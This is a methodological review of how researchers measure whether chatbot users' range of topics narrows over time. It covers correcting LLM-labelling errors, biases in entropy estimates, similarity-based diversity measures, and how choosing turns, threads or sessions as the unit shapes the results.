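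Later papers suggest that better models won't remove the problem entirely. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that leading models often disagree, and argues that choosing a model means choosing a pattern of errors. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), even labels with 95% accuracy can bias a result if the errors are related to what the study compares. Studies of narrowing compare chats over time, so errors related to time can bias their results.

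*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalysed a published study with many different models and prompts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and several models gave no usable answer for some prompts or texts, even after repeated attempts. If failures are more common for long or unusual conversations, the missing labels can also affect a trend. Failures were rare in the InVivoGPT study, where 246 conversations lacked a valid response.

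### Correcting topic shares with human labels

Researchers can correct for a model's errors if people label a random sample of the same conversations. One method, prediction-powered inference, measures how much the model overcounts a topic in the sample and subtracts this from the topic's share in the whole dataset. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula

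corrected share = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ),

where p̂ is the share that the model assigns to the topic and m is the number of conversations in the sample. Ŷⱼ is 1 if the model assigns conversation j to the topic and 0 if not, and Yⱼ is the same for the human label.

Suppose the model labels 30% of the conversations in a large dataset as programming. In a random sample of 200 of them, it gives that label to 60, while people give it to 44. The model overcounts by 16 out of 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected share is 22%. This estimate is right on average whatever kinds of errors the model makes, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct.

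The estimate's precision depends on how often the model and the human labelers disagree. If the model wrongly added 20 conversations and missed 4, the margin of error is about 4.7 percentage points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.7 points, so the model's labels add only a little precision here.

Design-based supervised learning works similarly but corrects the label of each conversation, which makes the results usable in a regression. If people check a random 10% of conversations, each correction counts ten times, because it also stands in for nine conversations that nobody checked. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and notes that it is sensitive to mistakes in the human labels. This is a serious limitation for topics because people often disagree about them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026)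 addresses this problem.

There is good evidence that some correction is necessary. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the confidence intervals based on uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value. But Baumann and colleagues found that correction, while greatly reducing false positives, made studies miss more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points. Using just 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues also found a trade-off between bias and variance when they compared the two correction methods on samples of realistic size.

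To measure trends, the human-labeled sample has to cover every period, because a correction based on late conversations may be wrong for early ones. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found that its models systematically overused some labels and underused others, which can distort trends. The researchers therefore tested a correction that accounted for the sampling rate in each decade.

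### Why entropy needs extra care

Correcting every topic's share and then computing entropy doesn't give an unbiased entropy. For one thing, corrected shares can be negative. If the model assigns 1% of conversations to astrology and overcounts it by 2 percentage points in the sample, the corrected share is −1%, and entropy can't be computed because a negative share has no logarithm. Setting negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest allows the calculation but adds a new bias.

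Random variation in the corrected shares also lowers entropy on average. Suppose a person divides conversations equally between two topics, and the corrected shares come out as 0.3 and 0.7 in half of all possible samples and as 0.7 and 0.3 in the other half. Both shares are right on average, but the entropy is 0.611 nats in every sample instead of the true 0.693, because any deviation from equal shares lowers it.

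For small deviations, the expected shortfall in entropy is approximately

½ Σ Var(p̂ᵢ) / pᵢ,

where Var(p̂ᵢ) is the variance of the estimated share of topic i. Dividing by pᵢ means that a given amount of variance does more harm in rare topics. For shares counted directly from n conversations, the formula reduces to (r − 1)/2n, where r is the number of topics. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives this as the leading term of the bias. With 40 topics and 200 human labels, it is about 0.10 nats, enough to lower the effective number of topics by about 9%. Corrected shares have a similar problem, and adding more machine-labelled conversations won't solve it, because much of the variation comes from the small human sample.

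Lin and colleagues bound entropy using linear functions of the true topic shares pᵢ, rather than computing it directly from estimated shares. For any fixed set of positive shares qᵢ that add up to 1, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ is at least as large as the true entropy, and equals it when q = p. Each bound is an average over conversations, so a human-labelled sample can estimate it without the bias caused by entropy's curvature. Their method also selects for expert review the labels where a correction would probably affect the result most, and it remains valid if the experts stop checking early.

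A study of narrowing usually needs the average change in entropy over many people, which is simpler to estimate by correcting each person's change than by correcting each topic's share. Suppose machine labels show an average rise of 0.30 nats among 300 people. The researcher picks 30 of them at random and has human annotators label all the conversations in their first and last windows. For these 30, the average rise is 0.32 nats with machine labels and 0.12 nats with human labels. The machine labels overstate the rise by 0.20 nats, so the corrected average for all 300 is 0.10 nats.

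The correction works because it is an ordinary average over people, even though each person's entropy is not an average over conversations. With 20 conversations per window, it requires 1,200 human labels, and participants have to agree to let someone read their chats. It removes the average effect of the model's errors, including errors that change over time. It does not remove the bias from having only 20 conversations in a window, because the entropies based on human labels have that bias too.

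## Six diversity measures applied to WildChat

Even with perfect labels, topic entropy doesn't reflect how similar the topics are, because it depends only on their shares. Someone who divides conversations evenly between Python and Java has the same entropy, 0.693 nats, as someone who divides them evenly between Python and grief, though most people would say the second person has the wider range. Merging Python and Java into one topic would fix this case, but it would also erase the difference between them. Other measures treat topics as partly different, depending on how far apart they are in meaning.

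Qiu and colleagues applied measures of both kinds to WildChat. Some of their results hold under every measure, while others change direction depending on the measure or on which concepts they include.

### Measures that use distance

The simplest measure is average pairwise distance, the mean distance between the embeddings of every pair of conversations. The distance is usually one minus the cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. This measure needs no topics.

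Rao's quadratic entropy applies the same idea to topics:

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j. Q is the expected distance between the topics of two conversations drawn independently. If all different topics are at distance 1 from each other, Q equals 1 − Σpᵢ², the chance that the two conversations have different topics. If the distances are squared straight-line distances between topic positions, Q is twice the variance of those positions, as *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* shows for species.

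Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), built similarity into the Hill numbers. Each pair of topics has a similarity zᵢⱼ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). The formula is

ᵠDᶻ = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼpⱼ)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

The inner sum is the average similarity between topic i and a randomly drawn conversation. At q = 1 the limit is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln Σⱼ zᵢⱼpⱼ), which equals exp(H) when different topics have zero similarity. At q = 2, with similarity defined as one minus distance, the result is 1/(1 − Q), so Rao's measure belongs to the same family. Counting similarity never raises the effective number of topics, because the inner sum is never smaller than pᵢ. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) incorrectly gives the ordinary Hill number as the smaller of the two.

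Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, combined effective numbers with a method that needs no topics. They start with a table of similarities between all n conversations, divide it by n and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are n numbers that summarize how many independent directions the conversations vary in. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of topic shares in the entropy formula:

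Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

For two conversations with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The Vendi score is 2 if the conversations have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical and 1.75 if s = 0.5. Leinster and Cobbold's formula gives 1.33 for the last pair, so the two effective numbers aren't interchangeable. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders q.

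Friedman and Dieng criticize average dissimilarity (Q) because it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. For 2, 4, 8 and 16 equally common, unrelated topics, Q is 0.50, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, while the Vendi score is 2, 4, 8 and 16. If someone goes from 16 such topics to 8, their Vendi score halves but their Q falls by only 7%.

### When entropy and distance disagree

Suppose a programmer has 20 conversations, five each about Python, Java, SQL and C++. A year later, the programmer has ten about Python and ten about grief. Let the distance be 0.2 between any two programming languages, 0.9 between Python and grief, and 0 between conversations on the same topic. Similarity is one minus distance.

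| Measure | Early: four languages | Late: Python and grief |
|---|---|---|
| Topic entropy, nats | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Effective number of topics | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Average pairwise distance | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Leinster and Cobbold, order 1 | 1.18 | 1.82 |
| Vendi score | 1.80 | 1.99 |

The programmer's range has halved when measured by entropy but tripled when measured by average pairwise distance. The Vendi score rises only slightly, because it gives more weight to the small differences among the four languages. The measures disagreed in the opposite direction for the AbemaTV viewers, whose cluster entropy rose while the average distance between their programmes fell.

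Distance-based measures still depend on a choice of granularity. An embedding model supplies distances, but Leinster and Cobbold's formula needs similarities, so the analyst has to choose how quickly similarity falls with distance. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) converts distance d to similarity z with z = e^(−ud), where u is a scaling factor. The programmer's effective number of topics rises from 1.16 to 1.42 with u = 1, but falls from 2.84 to 2.00 with u = 10. At u = 0 all topics count as identical, and as u grows the result approaches exp(H), so choosing u is much like choosing between broad and narrow topics.

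The choice of formula also matters. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann et al., 2026) compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 texts or simulated points. Each test changed one property of a set: the number of categories, how evenly the set was spread across them, or how far apart they were. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several others on all three properties. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best overall. This ranking may not hold for chat histories, where a window can contain only 20 conversations.

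Su and colleagues also found papers that use the same name for different formulas. "Remote-Clique", for example, is a sum of pairwise distances in one paper and a mean in another. Twenty conversations form 190 pairs and 40 form 780, so a sum would roughly quadruple when someone chats twice as much about the same things.

Distances between embeddings can also reflect the length of texts, so *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), a study of political discussions on Reddit, compares left-leaning and right-leaning users only on comments of similar length. In that comparison, the two groups moved closer together before ChatGPT existed and had stopped converging by its release. The average distance between a person's prompts may likewise change as the prompts grow longer, even if their subjects stay the same.

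*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* used distance to compare individual chatbot users' sessions with their own past sessions. Both the content of their tasks and their wording became more similar to those past sessions. Wording changed more, with its distance falling to 20–30% of its initial value after 15–20 sessions. Distances between users showed no such trend, so people were settling into their own habits rather than a common style. Entropy over topics could miss the change in content, since a person can move to more similar topics while keeping the same number of them.

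### Five million concepts in a tree

Qiu and colleagues analysed a version of WildChat with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They had a language model list the concepts in each conversation, separately for the user and the assistant, instead of giving the conversation a topic. They prompted the model to set a low bar for inclusion and to list related ideas as well as explicit ones. In one of the prompt's examples, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The related concepts for that user include "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality", which come from the model's associations and not from the user's words.

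This produced 5,446,744 concepts. Qiu and colleagues embedded them and used HDBSCAN to arrange them in a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom, larger and larger clusters above, and one cluster containing everything at the top. A language model then picked out the 2.5% (about 136,000) most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The researchers call these concepts value-laden and base most of their results on them.

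That filter suits a study of whether beliefs become locked in, but it limits what the results can show about a user's range of topics. A user who stops asking about cooking, travel and programming may show no change in value-laden concepts.

The study uses four diversity measures in six combinations of measure and filter. Three combinations use lineage diversity, the researchers' own measure. They apply it to all concepts, to the concepts left after removing templated messages, and to the value-laden concepts among those left. The other three combinations apply depth diversity, topic entropy and Jaccard distance to value-laden concepts.

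### How the four measures work

Lineage diversity compares concepts by their positions in the tree. For two concepts u and v drawn at random from a user's or a group's concepts, let l(u,v) be the smallest cluster that contains both. If |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree and |Tₗ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎| the number in that cluster, then

D = (ln |T| − ln E[|T| / |Tₗ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎|]) / ln |T|,

where E is the average over random pairs. If every pair has only the whole tree in common, the ratio is always 1 and D = 1. If all the concepts are identical, the smallest cluster is the concept itself, the ratio is |T| and D = 0. In a tree of a million concepts, D is 0.5 if every pair meets in a cluster of 1,000.

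Depth diversity also uses the smallest shared cluster. It averages the logarithm of that cluster's size minus its number of steps from the top of the tree. The subtraction is meant to correct for parts of the tree that are unusually large because people discuss them often. Qiu and colleagues developed this measure separately and stopped using it as their main measure because it was hard to interpret.

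For topic entropy, the researchers cut the tree into separate topics. They followed each branch down from the top to the first cluster holding at most 1% of all concepts, or about 54,000, and treated that cluster as one topic. This cut-off is coarse for value-laden concepts, which make up 2.5% of the total. If they all lay close together in the tree, three topics could hold them.

Jaccard distance compares conversations by the topics they contain. For two conversations with topic sets A and B, it is

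J(A,B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

or one minus the number of shared topics divided by the number that appear in either conversation. If one conversation touches on religion, politics and family, and another on politics, family, law and history, they share two of five topics and their distance is 0.6. Qiu and colleagues average this over all pairs of conversations. Despite its name, the measure ignores distance between topics: two conversations about neighbouring topics are as far apart as two about unrelated ones. It also uses the same 1% cut as topic entropy, so agreement between those two measures is weaker support than agreement between either of them and lineage diversity.

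### Results that agree and results that conflict

Qiu and colleagues first looked at pooled conversations. With GPT-4, diversity fell over time under every combination, although the fall in topic entropy was not quite significant (p = 0.07). With GPT-3.5, the results conflicted.

They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when WildChat switched to a new version of a model, by fitting a curve on each side of the switch date and comparing the slopes. For two of the three updates, the measures broadly agreed on a downward turn. The result for the third, to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, was less clear.

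Finally, they ran regressions on heavy users drawn from the most engaged 1%. The regressions estimate how a user's diversity changes with the number of updates so far, controlling for calendar time, language, conversation length and other factors. The table shows the two sets of GPT-3.5 results and the regressions.

| Measure and concepts | Trend with GPT-3.5 | Change in trend at the 0125 update | Effect of updates on individual users |
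|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden | Up (p < 0.05) | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.070) |
| Lineage, all | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.495) |
| Lineage, without templated messages | Up (p < 0.05) | Not significant (p = 0.15) | Down (p = 0.353) |
| Depth, value-laden | Down (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.41) | Down (p = 0.983) |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | Not significant (p = 0.09) | Up (p = 0.06) | Down (p = 0.035) |
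| Jaccard distance, value-laden | Up (p < 0.05) | Down (p = 0.63) | Down (p = 0.030) |

The trend with GPT-3.5 depends on both the filter and the measure. Lineage diversity falls when calculated over all concepts but rises when calculated over only value-laden ones. Among value-laden concepts, lineage diversity rises while depth diversity falls, even though both use the same tree. Each of these rows is statistically significant, and readers of a paper that reported only one would not see the conflict.

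At the 0125 update, topic entropy rose for value-laden concepts while lineage diversity fell. This could happen if people spread their questions over more topics but kept repeating the same few concepts within each. The rise in entropy is just short of statistical significance, however, so it could also be due to chance.

The effect on individual users is the most relevant result for narrowing, because the pooled trends can come from changes in who used each model. All six estimates are negative, but they come from overlapping groups of users and concepts, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Six independent estimates would all be negative by chance 1 time in 64 if updates had no effect.

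Only topic entropy and Jaccard distance, the two measures that share the 1% cut, showed significant effects. Value-laden lineage diversity had p = 0.070, which is too close to 0.035 to show that updates affect one kind of diversity and not the other.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because the units of topic entropy are unclear. Its coefficient is −0.106 per update. If topic entropy is measured in nats, each update lowers the effective number of topics by about 10%. But the regression for Jaccard distance has a residual variance of 0.495, which is impossible for a quantity between 0 and 1, so the researchers must have rescaled it. They may have rescaled topic entropy too.

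Qiu and colleagues' summary for general readers reports "noticeable and sustained drops" in the variety of concepts after new versions. It omits the disagreement between measures and the four regressions that found no significant effect. The paper itself describes the evidence more cautiously, as early-stage.

### Time trends for the same person

The regressions also estimate a time trend separate from the effect of updates. It was negative under all six combinations but significant only for topic entropy and Jaccard distance (both p < 0.001). Topic entropy therefore indicates that heavy users narrowed over the year, while value-laden lineage diversity gives no clear evidence that they did (p = 0.281).

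The regressions also include a variable for how much of a user's own period of activity has passed, which had no significant effect under any combination. This doesn't rule out narrowing, because the variable rises with calendar time for each user, which makes their effects hard to separate in a regression.

In an exploratory analysis, diversity tended to fall with engagement among heavy users and rise with it among light users. Qiu and colleagues suspect that light users who got little variety from the chatbot left, which would make the remaining ones look more diverse. The pattern partly matches Hicke and Tomlinson's WildChat results, in which only the less active users clearly broadened.

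The time trends also come from different amounts of data, so the measure may not be the only reason they differ.

| Measure and concepts | Observations | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage, value-laden | 3,556 | 181 |
| Lineage, all | 4,571 | 197 |
| Lineage, without templated messages | 7,261 | 272 |
| Depth, value-laden | 7,261 | 272 |
| Topic entropy, value-laden | 4,081 | 227 |
| Jaccard distance, value-laden | 3,979 | 227 |

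The regression for topic entropy has 46 more users than the one for value-laden lineage diversity. The regression that excludes templated messages has more observations than the one with all concepts, though removing messages should leave less data. Depth diversity supposedly covers only value-laden concepts, but its regression has exactly as many observations and users as the one that includes other concepts, possibly because the researchers ran it without the value-laden filter. Running all the measures on the same users and periods would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

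### Is lineage diversity the better measure?

Qiu and colleagues prefer lineage diversity because topic entropy can treat similar concepts as entirely different. Entropy counts concepts in different clusters as unrelated, however close they are, and concepts in the same cluster as identical. This criticism is fair, but lineage diversity also has a weakness.

In its formula, |T| cancels out of the numerator, which leaves

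D = −ln E[1 / |Tₗ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎|] / ln |T|.

The average is over inverse cluster sizes, so pairs that share a very small cluster dominate it. An identical pair contributes 1, while an unrelated pair in a tree of a million concepts contributes 0.000001. If 1% of pairs are identical and the rest are unrelated, the average is about 0.01 and D is about 0.33. The next table compares D with a simpler score that averages the logarithm of each pair's cluster size and divides by ln |T|.

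| Pairs in a tree of a million concepts | Lineage diversity | Average of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% identical, 99% unrelated | 0.333 | 0.990 |
| 1% identical, 99% meeting in a cluster of 1,000 | 0.327 | 0.495 |

Between the second and third rows, almost all of the person's concepts move from all over the tree into a thousandth of it, but lineage diversity hardly changes. Once a few pairs are identical, the measure mostly reflects repetition and barely depends on how related the other concepts are, which Qiu and colleagues wanted to include.

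A little repetition is enough to reach this point. If ten of a user's 100 concept mentions are the same and the rest are unrelated, 0.9% of pairs are identical and D is 0.34. Heavy users who return to the same political or religious questions could easily repeat themselves that often.

The value of 0.33 isn't absurd in itself. Lineage diversity is the logarithm of Leinster and Cobbold's effective number of order 2, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It defines the similarity of two concepts as one divided by the size of the smallest cluster containing both. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.33 corresponds to 100 effective concepts. Two random draws from 100 equally common, unrelated concepts would match 1% of the time. Reporting 100 effective concepts would be clearer, because 0.33 looks very narrow on a scale that ends at 1.

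Depth diversity averages logarithms, so a few identical pairs can't dominate it in the same way. Updates had practically no measured effect on individual users' depth diversity (p = 0.983). This weakens the case that updates made users' concepts less related to one another, although here too it is unclear which concepts the regression included.

Lineage diversity has an advantage over topic entropy when the amount of data varies. The number of samples behind each value strongly predicted topic entropy (p < 0.001) but not value-laden lineage diversity (p = 0.584). Lineage diversity is an average over pairs of different mentions, so it is right on average even in small samples, where entropy tends to be too low. The regressions control for the number of samples only linearly, but the shortfall in entropy isn't linear. Some of the significant time trend in topic entropy could therefore come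 from changes in how much people wrote.

Lineage diversity also depends on what other users talk about. If the tree contains 50,000 programming concepts and only 500 about orchids, Python and Java may share a cluster of 50,000, while two orchid species share one of 500. The measure then places the two languages much further apart than the two orchids. A user who moves from programming to orchids can appear to narrow for that reason alone, as with clusters that follow the population.

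## What counts as one user and one conversation

Every measure described so far requires a set of units that belong to one person. Researchers divide the stream of messages in a chat history into units in different ways. Some label each message or each turn (a prompt and its answer). Others label each thread (a conversation as the app stores it) or each session (a period of activity that ends with a long pause). Researchers can also start a new unit wherever the subject changes, or have a language model list the concepts in each conversation, as Qiu and colleagues did.

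### One history, five results

Suppose a person types 20 turns in five threads over two sittings. In the first sitting, they spend ten turns on a programming bug, then ask one question about cooking and one about travel, each in a new thread. In the second, they return to the first thread for six more turns about the bug, then ask one question about health and one about music, each in a new thread.

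| Unit | Units per topic | What gets more weight | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | Programming 16, the others 1 each | Long exchanges | 2.18 |
| Thread | 1 each | Subjects that the person splits over many threads | 5.00 |
| Session, labelled by its main topic | Programming 2, the others 0 | Whatever takes up most of a sitting | 1.00 |
| Stretch on one subject | Programming 2, the others 1 each | Subjects that the person returns to | 4.76 |
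| Extracted concept | Programming 8, the others 2 each | Subjects discussed in detail | 4.00 |

The last row assumes that a model extracts eight concepts from the programming thread and two from each of the others, and that the researcher then groups the concepts by topic. Topic entropy for the same 20 turns is 0.778 nats when counted by turn and 1.609 nats when counted by thread.

Counting turns shows how a person's exchanges with the assistant are divided, but the count also depends on how good the answers are. If a better model had fixed the bug in 4 turns instead of 16, the effective number by turn would have been 4.00 instead of 2.18. A person can therefore seem to broaden because the assistant has improved at their main subject.

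A stretch of messages on one subject is probably the best unit for studying the range of subjects people bring to an assistant. The number of stretches doesn't depend on how long a problem takes to solve or when the person opens a new thread. But apps don't record where the subject changes, so the researcher has to find these points.

### Several topics in one thread

People who keep typing in an open thread can seem to have fewer interests than people who start a new thread for each question. Suppose someone makes twelve requests, two on each of six topics. If every request has its own thread, the person has 6 effective topics (1.792 nats). If the person types the same requests into three long threads and the researcher labels each thread by its main topic, the person has at most 3 effective topics (1.099 nats).

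Someone who switched from the first habit to the second would appear to lose half their range. The opposite switch can hide real narrowing. If a person first makes requests on six topics in three threads, and later makes twelve requests on only three topics in twelve threads, the effective number of topics can be 3 both times.

Labels based on the start of a thread have the same problem. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) sorted 295,000 conversations into 150 clusters using at most the first 512 characters of each opening message, so nothing later in a conversation affected its cluster.

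*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) divides long chats into chunks, for example of 10 or 20 turns, and discards chunks that have no single main topic. It then gives the chat the most common label among the remaining chunks. This makes the labels more reliable, but a study of narrowing that did the same would discard the passages where people moved between subjects.

Another option is to label each conversation with every topic that is clearly present, as *ThoughtTrace* (2026) does. If each of the three long threads contains two of the six topics and counts half under each, the effective number of topics is 6 again. But a passing question then gets as much weight as the thread's main subject.

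### Ending a session after a pause

Cutting threads into sessions can also make a person look more concentrated. Suppose someone has six threads in an early window, each on a different topic and each finished in one session. A later window also has six threads on six topics, but one is about a thesis and takes 15 sessions, while the others take one each. Counting by thread gives 6 effective topics in both windows. Counting by session gives the later window 15 units about the thesis and 5 about other topics, so the effective number falls to 2.6. The person returns to the thesis more often than to anything else, but they haven't dropped any subject.

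Studies of web use commonly end a session after 30 minutes without activity. *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces this rule to a 1995 study of web browsing by Catledge and Pitkow. Users in that study averaged 9.3 minutes between actions. Catledge and Pitkow added 1.5 standard deviations to get a cutoff of 25.5 minutes, which later researchers gradually rounded up to 30.

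Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond the Session Timeout*, tested how well such limits separate people's tasks. They took three days of searches from each of 312 Yahoo users and had annotators group the 8,226 queries into goals and missions. A goal is a single need, such as buying a car battery, and a mission is a set of related goals, such as maintaining a car. The 30-minute rule would have split 15% of goals. Users also interrupted 17% of missions with other missions or came back to them later, so even perfectly placed cuts would split these missions.

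The table shows how often each method was right about whether two consecutive queries belonged to different goals or missions.

| Method | Goals | Missions |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess that nothing new has begun | 54.2% | 70.9% |
| 5-minute limit | 71.2% | 75.6% |
| 30-minute limit | 66.5% | 78.6% |
| 60-minute limit | 64.2% | 77.6% |
| 120-minute limit | 62.0% | 76.1% |
| Best combination of wording and other clues | 93.0% | 90.8% |

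About a quarter of the queries exactly repeated the one before, and such repeats are easy to classify by their wording. Without them, the best combination scored 87.3% for goals and 84.4% for missions. The 30-minute limit scored 57.2% for goals, worse than the 63.1% from guessing that every query starts a new goal.

Halfaker and colleagues defend using time limits to find sittings rather than tasks. They plotted the time between users' actions on a logarithmic scale for several online services. In most cases, the times clustered around one minute and around one day, with a valley at about an hour. They fitted a bell curve to each cluster and set the limit where a pause was equally likely to belong to either. This gave limits of 29 minutes for Wikipedia's mobile app and 115 minutes for AOL searches. The times between questions on Stack Overflow, a programming site, had no clear valley, and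 the method gave a limit of 335 minutes. They recommend one hour as a rule of thumb, but advise researchers to check for a valley in their own data first.

They also argue that some earlier research confused sessions with tasks, since people often do several unrelated things in one sitting. This is a good defence of sessions as a measure of activity, but also a reason not to give a session a single topic label.

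Slow answers are a further difficulty in chats with AI assistants. If a researcher starts a new session whenever the user's messages are more than 30 minutes apart, and the user waits 40 minutes for an answer, the next message will start a new session. Measuring the pause from the end of the answer avoids this.

### Detecting a change of subject

Guo, Metallinou and colleagues (2018) divided conversations by topic in *Topic-based Evaluation for Conversational Bots*. They analysed tens of thousands of conversations from the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built bots for Amazon's voice assistant. A classifier gave every utterance a topic, and two or more consecutive turns on the same topic, excluding small talk, formed a "sub-conversation". The researchers measured a bot's breadth by the number of topics with at least one sub-conversation, and suggested the entropy of topics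 across sub-conversations as a sign of balance.

In their example, a user talks about music for three turns and then asks about politics once. The breadth is 1, because politics lasted only one turn. Excluding single-turn topics makes sense for judging whether a bot can keep a conversation going, but it would remove many ordinary questions from a chat history. WildChat conversations average 1.7 turns, according to Karnam and colleagues.

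More recent studies use language models to decide where to split a thread. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, studied 105 engineers who used a chatbot while building a large demonstration network. They considered whole threads unsuitable for analysis because one thread could cover several unrelated topics. GPT-4.1 divided the 815 threads into 1,267 segments, starting a new one when a new topic appeared but not when the user referred back to earlier messages. Junior engineers had 1.64 segments per thread and the network's lead engineers had 1.30, so labelling whole threads would have hidden more topic changes per thread for the junior engineers.

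Some services have no threads. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) examined a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, where users had no button for starting a new conversation. A language model judged whether each message continued the current conversation, and a gap of more than 48 hours always ended it. Under this rule, 66% of queries started a new conversation, so the average conversation had about 1.5 queries.

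How finely these methods divide a conversation depends on what they count as a change of subject. In its instructions, *Def-DTS* (2025), a method for segmenting dialogue, counts a move from art to food as a topic shift, but not a move from pets to huskies, because huskies are a subtopic of pets. Nakamura and Eguchi's much finer rule separated a question about configuring one network device from a question about a fault on another. If both segments later get the label "networking", the finer division adds no topic but doubles the weight of networking.

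Language models vary greatly in how well they detect topic shifts. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) joined pieces of different conversations and tested how well ten models could detect, at each user message, whether the topic had changed. Models were graded by F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every shift and reports no false ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.97 on question-and-answer conversations and 0.76 on casual ones. GPT-4o-mini scored lower than o3 on the question-and-answer conversations (0.61) but higher on the casual ones (0.81). A small Mistral model scored 0.21 and 0.30.

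Most of the models were also more likely to miss topic shifts that came later in a conversation. If a person's conversations get longer over the years, such a detector will merge more of their later topics, which can look like narrowing.

These scores may understate how well a model can find changes of subject in chat histories, because all ten models are well behind today's best and saw only the messages up to the point they were judging, while a researcher can supply the whole thread. They may also overstate it, because real changes of subject are often more gradual than the joins that Sinha and colleagues created. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025), a study of students' group discussions, reports that topic transitions were among the most error-prone categories. The human coders also found it ambiguous when a group had really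 changed topic, so some disagreement about where to cut will remain however good the model is.

### Thread length in different datasets

A thread in one dataset can contain much more than a thread in another. To compare their InVivoGPT data with WildChat, Karnam and colleagues picked 300 WildChat users at random from the 837 active enough to qualify for InVivoGPT.

| Average | InVivoGPT | Heavy WildChat users |
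|---|---|---|
| Conversations per user | 460.8 | 418.3 |
| Turns per conversation | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Hours from start to end of a conversation | 16.6 | 0.4 |

Six turns rarely take 16.6 hours of continuous typing, so at least some InVivoGPT participants must have returned to old threads. The standard deviation was 198.7 hours, and a few very long-lasting threads probably raise the average duration. Automated prompts may also shorten the average WildChat conversation. Even so, one label per conversation covers, on average, more than twice as many turns in InVivoGPT and is likely to hide more topics there.

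Thread length can also change within one person's history. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, conversations became shorter over time among low- and middle-activity WildChat users, the same groups whose number of distinct subjects rose. If these users began opening a new thread for each question, labels for whole conversations would show more subjects even if the users' interests stayed the same. On Bing Copilot, middle-activity users' conversations also became shorter, but their number of subjects fell, so that fall is probably not explained by users merging more subjects into each thread. Merging probably doesn't explain the rising diversity in InVivoGPT either, because it lowers measured diversity.

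### Memory, projects and the habit of starting a new thread

Interviews suggest that people's reasons for opening a thread often have little to do with its subject. *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight intensive users of language models. One kept trying alternatives in the same chat until it looked like "a graveyard of half-finished ideas". Another copied everything into a new chat to try a different approach, and said this added five minutes of work. A third moved single paragraphs into new chats to revise them, then reassembled the text by hand. The same piece of work could therefore take up one thread or several, depending on the person.

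Memory might encourage people to open more threads, since they no longer have to copy as much background into each one. It could also remove a reason for opening them, because a new thread would no longer guarantee separation from past chats. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study on the memory of AI companions, started a new thread to keep an earlier personal issue out of a new task.

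Projects could also change people's habits. OpenAI describes them as a way to keep related chats, files and instructions together, with the option of limiting memory to the project. In a post on the company's forum, *ChatGPT needs a self-organizing long-term workspace, not just chat history*, a bakery owner explains how one-off questions about recipes grow into product development, pricing and marketing. The owner tries to keep everything in one chat but finds this unrealistic, and would like to merge several chats into a project. If the researcher labels whole threads, someone who splits up such a chat would appear to broaden their range of topics.

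This evidence consists of a few people's accounts, and none of it compares the same users' threads before and after a new feature. A researcher with complete histories could make that comparison by counting the single-subject stretches in each thread around the date the feature was introduced.

### What counts as a user

Measuring narrowing also requires deciding which conversations belong to the same person. WildChat has no logins, so it links conversations by a hash of the internet address, a code that stands for the address without revealing it. People in a household or office can share an address, and a person can have several as they move between devices and networks.

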